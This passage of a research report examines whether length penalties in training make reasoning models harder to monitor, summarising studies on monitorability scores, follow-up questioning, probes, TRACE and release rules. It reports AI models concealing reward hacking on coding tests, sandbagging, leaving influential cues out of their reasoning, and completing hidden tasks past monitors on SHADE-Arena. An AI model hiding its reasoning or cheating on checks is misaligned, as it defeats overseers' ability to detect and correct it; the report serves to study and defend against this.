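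On Olmo3-7B, Kimi's reward removed more text than the 512-token target, but only the 512-token target reduced monitorability by more than 0.2. The lengths were measured on general-knowledge questions and may differ on medical ones. A model that has lost a quarter of its maths score may have changed in other ways that hide a cue. Few developers would release such a model, so the milder losses under Kimi's reward and ThinkPrune are a better guide to what to expect from a usable compressed model.

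### Missing steps in a larger model

The largest model tested directly is GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained it for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions, using the penalty from the Xiaomi study to shorten its reasoning. The penalty applies only when all the rollouts for a problem are correct.

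The evaluation used a judge model rather than planted cues. The judge rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it unaided). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Test | Median reasoning length | Monitorability (out of 4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
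| GPQA-Diamond | 881 → 261 tokens | 3.79 → 3.48 | 50.4% → 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 89 tokens | 3.96 → 3.87 | 78.6% → 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 2,646 → 1,255 tokens | 3.87 → 3.63 | 77.9% → 58.8% |

On GPQA-Diamond, coverage fell from 3.67 to 3.24. The combined scores imply that legibility fell less, from about 3.9 to 3.7. The remaining reasoning was mostly readable but left out steps. The weakest reasoning declined more than the average. When the researchers took the lowest-rated of four responses to each question, the score fell from 3.64 to 3.14. This matters for oversight because a single opaque response may be the important one.

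Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 19-point loss on AIME. As with L1's smallest target, the model's reasoning became less informative, but the model had also become less capable. The researchers could recover part of the lost monitorability with further training.

The compressed model also more often followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, in 9% of attempts compared with 3%. Shorter texts have fewer chances to break a rule, but the rate was still 6% after correcting for length. Such instructions roughly test whether a model could choose to keep something out of its chain of thought. Most attempts still failed, so this is weak evidence of a new ability to hide things.

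### Reasoning that is necessary but omits the cause

A chain of thought can contain every step of a sound argument and still leave out something that changed the answer. Necessity, the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for expecting reasoning to be monitorable, therefore offers only limited reassurance, since the text a model needs to reach its answer may not mention that influence.

Bürger and colleagues demonstrated this with models that had not been trained with a length penalty. In one test, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, which rules out reasoning written to justify an answer it had already reached. They then removed one fact at a time from the patient's description and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

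The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

The researchers next tested whether these facts affected the model only when it gave its answer. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact, inserted the fact into the question, and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. The facts had therefore mostly acted by changing the reasoning, even though they did not appear in it as reasons.

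A developer can't infer from stable accuracy that the model's written reasoning still shows what influenced its answers. The base model should be tested too, because an influence it never wrote down can't be counted as a loss from the penalty.

### Length limits during training

One experiment suggests that a tighter limit on response length can help monitoring. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths for 400 steps with three maximum response lengths. They tested it with planted hints and calculated g-mean² as the simple product of the two rates.

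| Length limit in training | Maths questions | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model trained with the longest limit solved slightly more problems but was the hardest to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that more room encourages diffuse, redundant reasoning, which makes the influence harder for a monitor to find. Problem difficulty could also contribute. Under a tight limit, hard problems earn fewer rewards, so the model learns more from easy ones. In a separate comparison, training on easy problems gave an average of 0.39, while training on hard ones gave 0.21.

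The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and several of the scores are close to the 0.25 that a coin toss would get. It is also compatible with OpenAI's result. A model trained under a short limit could be easier to monitor than one trained under a long limit, even if both become easier to monitor when they think for longer.

Xiong and colleagues also found that ordinary training on maths, with no length reward, raised g-mean² by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, averaged over two models. Gains of this kind could have hidden some of the damage in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' direct tests, because they had no copy trained without the penalty for comparison.

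### Whether shorter reasoning stays readable

Penalising length might also lead a model to reason in a shorthand that people can't read. A project in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried to produce such a shorthand in late 2025 and largely failed.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with a reward like the exact version of L1. Missing the target by 500 tokens usually lowered the reward as much as a wrong answer did. In a short run with targets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model wrote about 270 tokens when asked for 10 and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% at the 500-token target. In a longer run with a 50-token target, it mostly stopped doing useful work and adjusted its text to be exactly 50 tokens long.

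They also tried lowering the target gradually and allowing a margin around it. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text was not always coherent, but people could generally read it. The researchers found no good example of unreadable reasoning that still worked. They got nonsense words alongside correct answers when they made the model sample less-likely tokens during training, but that change is unrelated to length.

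In the run with falling targets, the model tended to plan in its reasoning block and do the calculations in its answer. A monitor that reads only the reasoning block would miss those calculations, so it should receive the whole response.

A badly designed penalty can still make reasoning harder to read. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which the penalty counted words, and models learned to evade it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a long passage presumably counted as only a few words, a problem that counting tokens avoids.

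By some definitions, compression makes reasoning more legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, redundancy and backtracking against a text, because verbose reasoning tires human readers and hinders weaker models that oversee stronger ones. Bian and colleagues found that their ExpThink training cut words such as "wait" and "however" by 79% and the number of reasoning steps by 63%, which would improve a text on most of these measures. But the judge in Anwar and colleagues' experiment rated compressed reasoning as slightly harder to follow. Removing detours makes a text quicker to read, but it becomes harder to follow if the steps between statements are removed too.

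### Why the studies disagree

Two earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe also had differing results. MacDermott and colleagues found that their word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalising reasoning above a set length.

The results disagree partly because the pressure to shorten reasoning varied in strength. The clearest losses in monitoring came under L1's smallest length target and in GPT-OSS-120B, where maths accuracy also fell sharply. Monitors kept most of their ability to spot a cue under Kimi's reward and ThinkPrune, where accuracy mostly held. This suggests that developers can preserve most of that ability if they stop compressing before accuracy suffers, but the pattern may not hold for frontier models, which depend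 less on their written reasoning.

Detection also depends on whether the cue is explicit or implicit. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared the two in seven frontier models, without any length-penalised training. In two of four settings, monitors detected implicit cues 41 to 46 percentage points less often. When using the cue required several steps of reasoning, detection in one setting rose from 12% to 51%. Implicit cues were also harder to detect in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, but training affected both kinds in much the same way. Two studies of the same penalty could therefore report very different scores because one stated its cue openly and the other hid it in an email.

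Anwar and colleagues' ratings can't show whether a monitor can still detect what drove an answer, because they measure whether the argument is complete. A chain of thought that gives a full clinical case for cyproheptadine could get the highest scores for coverage and legibility without revealing why the model chose it.

### Long agentic tasks

None of the direct tests covers a model that works on its own for hours, calling tools and reading their results, although incidents such as the one at Hugging Face make this the setting where monitoring matters most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a hidden task to complex agentic work and tests whether a monitor notices, but it was too difficult for the models they could train. In preliminary experiments, even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

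Results on single questions could overstate or understate how much a length penalty harms the monitoring of agents. An agent produces far more text for a monitor to read, and *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), which did not study length penalties, found that longer agentic trajectories remained more monitorable than shorter ones. But an agent's plan may be spread over many rounds, each with only a few lines of reasoning. If a penalty removes the line that connects a file transfer to its harmful purpose, every round might look harmless by itself.

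The missing experiment needs two copies of a model strong enough to do the hidden task, one trained with a length penalty and one without. Frontier developers already have such models. They could run both copies on the same tasks and give the monitor each full trajectory without telling it what to look for.

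## Keeping oversight workable when reasoning is short

If a length penalty has made a model harder to monitor, the developer can use part of the saved compute to recover the lost information. Of the measures below, only retraining has direct evidence from a length-penalised model. The evidence for the others comes from models run at low effort settings or given ordinary training.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

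Larger models may need to write down less of their thinking. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and programming problems. It ran every model at a range of effort settings and compared g-mean² at equal capability, with capability measured as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and a programming test.

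A developer could generally run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model reached a similar pass rate and was easier to monitor, but used more inference compute.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters answers in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 10,000 tokens for the same accuracy. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model uses 200 trillion operations and the small one 400 trillion, before counting attention. With 400 trillion operations, the large model could write 2,000 tokens and would probably be slightly more accurate. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" both for the small model's extra compute and for the capability lost by not spending that compute on the large model.

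OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was clearly off the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so a smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also did not account for delay. In the example, the user waits for ten times as many tokens, although the smaller model produces each one faster.

The experiment did not test length penalties, but it suggests comparing a large model with a smaller, uncompressed one before compressing the large one. The smaller model is the better choice if it reaches the same accuracy for similar compute and has a higher g-mean².

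### Follow-up questions

OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The original prompt, reasoning and answer stay in the context, and the monitor reads the new reasoning as well as the old.

This improved monitorability on average across OpenAI's evaluations and four of its reasoning models, especially at low reasoning effort. Repeating the question and giving the monitor all the new reasoning helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

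The gain at low effort is encouraging for compressed models, which also write little. But compression would probably shorten the follow-up reasoning too. If the model has effort settings, the developer can try asking the follow-up question at a higher setting. OpenAI suggests this might work better if training prepared models for a change of effort mid-conversation.

A leading question may also produce false confessions, so the developer should ask it about uninfluenced answers too and count the false alarms.

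The extra compute is modest if the developer asks follow-up questions about only some responses. Suppose a service generates a million responses a day, averaging 1,000 tokens, and the developer follows up on 2% of them with five questions that take 500 tokens each. That adds 50 million tokens to a billion, or 5%, plus the compute needed to reread the context.

Choosing which 2% to question is harder. When Qwen3-8B argued for cyproheptadine without mentioning the cue, nothing in the text would have made a monitor suspicious. So the developer should pick some responses at random and others because a mistake would be serious. Questioning an agent can prevent harm only if it happens before the agent takes a risky action.

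Developers can also use the saved compute to run a better monitor. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better, as did reasoning monitors at higher effort. Performance improved faster with effort when the monitor could read the chain of thought.

### Retraining after compression

Anwar and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS-120B after compressing it, using a reward for reasoning that makes the answer easier to predict. The model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer for each question, and each pair earns

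reward = [log p(answer, given its own reasoning) − log (average p(answer, given each reasoning in the group))] / answer length in tokens

Suppose two chains of thought lead to different one-token answers. If each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the other answer 0.1, each answer's average probability is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If both chains are so vague that either answer has a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.

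The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the model can change which answers follow from a given chain of thought, which makes a private code harder to develop. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

The table shows the results after 200 compression steps and retraining with the looser of two limits on change.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: base → compressed → retrained |
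|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% |

The size of the recovery is uncertain. On GPQA-Diamond, the 56.3% figure implies a judge's rating of about 3.66 out of 4. But the paper's comparison with a simpler variant of its method lists 3.47 for the retrained model, no better than the compressed model's 3.48. The two sets of ratings may have been graded differently, so a developer should check the gain on their own model.

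Like the judge's ratings, the reward can miss an omitted cause, such as the cue in the cyproheptadine case. Still, the method made hidden cheating easier to detect in a different experiment that did not involve compression. Anwar and colleagues used it to retrain a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and conceal it. The model's cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1% to 37%.

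### Signals other than the wording

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole without solving the task, and the model's written reasoning can still look sound when this happens. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) therefore measures how much of the reasoning the model needed.

Their method, TRACE, cuts a chain of thought at several points and makes the model answer immediately from each one. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. For example, an honest solution might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for a score of 0.33. A response that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.4, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.90. The researchers suspect hacking when a response scores higher than the same model's average before reinforcement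 learning.

One test of TRACE hid the right answers to maths problems in the problem numbers. On a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the reasoning. (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.) In a similar test on code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. These loopholes were artificial, and real ones may be subtler. The length of the reasoning did not help to detect hacking, because it changed in much the same way in hacking and honest models.

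Wang and colleagues did not test length-penalised models, but shortening the reasoning might make honest solutions look like hacks. TRACE gives a higher score when a model can answer correctly after a smaller share of its reasoning. Trimming every part equally would therefore not change the score, and removing checks that come after the answer would lower it. But if the model learns to do the early steps without writing them, it may already answer correctly after a quarter of its written reasoning, and an honest solution would then score like a hack.

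A threshold taken from the base model could therefore be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which overthinking raises the scores, and suggest measuring the effect on problems known to have no loopholes. A developer could set a compressed model's threshold using that model's scores on such problems, where it can't have hacked. This won't help with questions that the model can answer without any reasoning.

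TRACE also takes more compute than reading the text. With ten cut-off points and five answers at each, auditors would have to generate and grade 50 short answers per response. TRACE therefore suits auditing checkpoints and training problems better than monitoring all user traffic. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores in training would teach models to hack in ways TRACE misses.

Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Anwar and colleagues used one to predict whether an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model would respond unsafely to harmful requests. On three benchmarks, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) was 69% to 74%, compared with 61% to 68% for language models that read the reasoning. However, a probe needs labelled examples, so it works only for risks the developer has anticipated.

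### Monitorability at each checkpoint

Developers can catch a loss of monitorability early by measuring it at every checkpoint, along with accuracy and length. The easiest test is to have a judge model rate coverage and legibility, using a prompt that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Anwar and colleagues used the same ratings, which need no planted cues. The Google DeepMind researchers offer the prompt for tracking the effects of design decisions and warn that it doesn't replace adversarial tests.

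Tests with planted cues show more, but chance can distort their results. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Late in a reinforcement learning run, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, but monitorability seemed to fall because the monitor lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that had not happened.

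The error came from small samples. OpenAI compared 30 responses with the cue and 30 without it, and kept every question where the cue seemed to have an effect. Even when a cue does nothing, chance produces an apparent effect on almost half of the questions.

Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to check whether the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and calculate the score from the other 40%. They report no score if fewer than 10% of the questions meet that threshold. Without such a filter, a developer might blame the length penalty for a drop that is only noise.

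### What developers publish

Guan and colleagues also announced that OpenAI would include monitorability results in the system cards (safety reports published with a model) of future frontier reasoning models. The commitment lasts as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI added results to the cards of four earlier models and released most of its test data.

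OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra has since reported an unfavourable result: the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all customer use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

In its January 2026 *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends that developers publish monitorability scores in model cards and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. It also recommends architectures that have to write out long reasoning, and advises against training reasoning to "look nice". The group qualifies its advice with phrases such as "all else equal" and gives no figure for an acceptable loss.

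The brief does not mention length penalties, but it advises developers, where appropriate, not to train the chain of thought for any purpose except better outputs and actions. Read strictly, that advice covers length penalties. However, the brief's stated concern is that polished reasoning will stop matching what the model does, and a length penalty doesn't directly reward polish.

Meta trained Muse Spark with a length penalty, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) measures whether the model can evade a monitor when told to. Without a monitor, Muse Spark completed both the main task and the hidden one in 36.2% of attempts on SHADE-Arena. This fell to 8.8% with a monitor that saw only its actions and responses, and to below 2% when the monitor also read its reasoning. The reasoning was therefore still useful to a monitor on complex agentic tasks. The test didn't include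 a copy trained without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty had made the reasoning less useful.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives a success rate of 6.8%. The fairer comparison is with the earlier figure of below 2%, rather than 8.8%, because the monitor in the July test could read the reasoning. The new model was also better at the tasks, which may explain the rise. Neither report's section on monitorability gives the strength of the length penalty or compares versions trained with and without it.

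### A sample release rule

A developer can turn these measurements into a rule by setting limits on them before training. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each compares the length-penalised model with its base model.

| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tokens at equal accuracy, on a sample of real requests | At least 25% fewer |
| Accuracy in each difficulty group | At most 2 points lower |
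| g-mean² on each test with planted cues | At most 0.05 lower |
| Influenced answers that the monitor misses, per 1,000 questions | At most 5 more |
| Judge's rating of the worst of four responses, out of 4 | At most 0.1 lower |

The model has to meet every limit, so a large saving in tokens can't make up for a loss of accuracy or monitorability.

The tests need large samples because the developer must be reasonably sure that the true loss is within the limit. If the monitor flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 80% of the others for both models, the developer needs about 1,800 answers of each kind per model. That sample gives 95% confidence that g-mean² has fallen by less than 0.05, and a 95% chance of passing a model with no loss. If the cue sways a tenth of the answers, the developer must ask each model about 18,000 questions to get enough influenced answers.

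GPT-OSS-120B would have failed this rule after 200 compression steps, and again after retraining. The retrained model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was still about 56% shorter than the base model's. However, its accuracy on AIME was 14 points lower, and the judge's rating of its worst responses was about 0.20 lower. AIME accuracy had already fallen 17 points by step 100, so the developer would have to stop sooner or weaken the penalty.

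The right monitorability limits depend on how people will use the model. An agent that can move money or change files needs stricter limits than a chatbot without tools. The developer should also compare each new model with both its predecessor and a fixed reference. Four releases that each lose 0.05 would together lower g-mean² by 0.20, nearly as much as L1's smallest target did on the medical cues.
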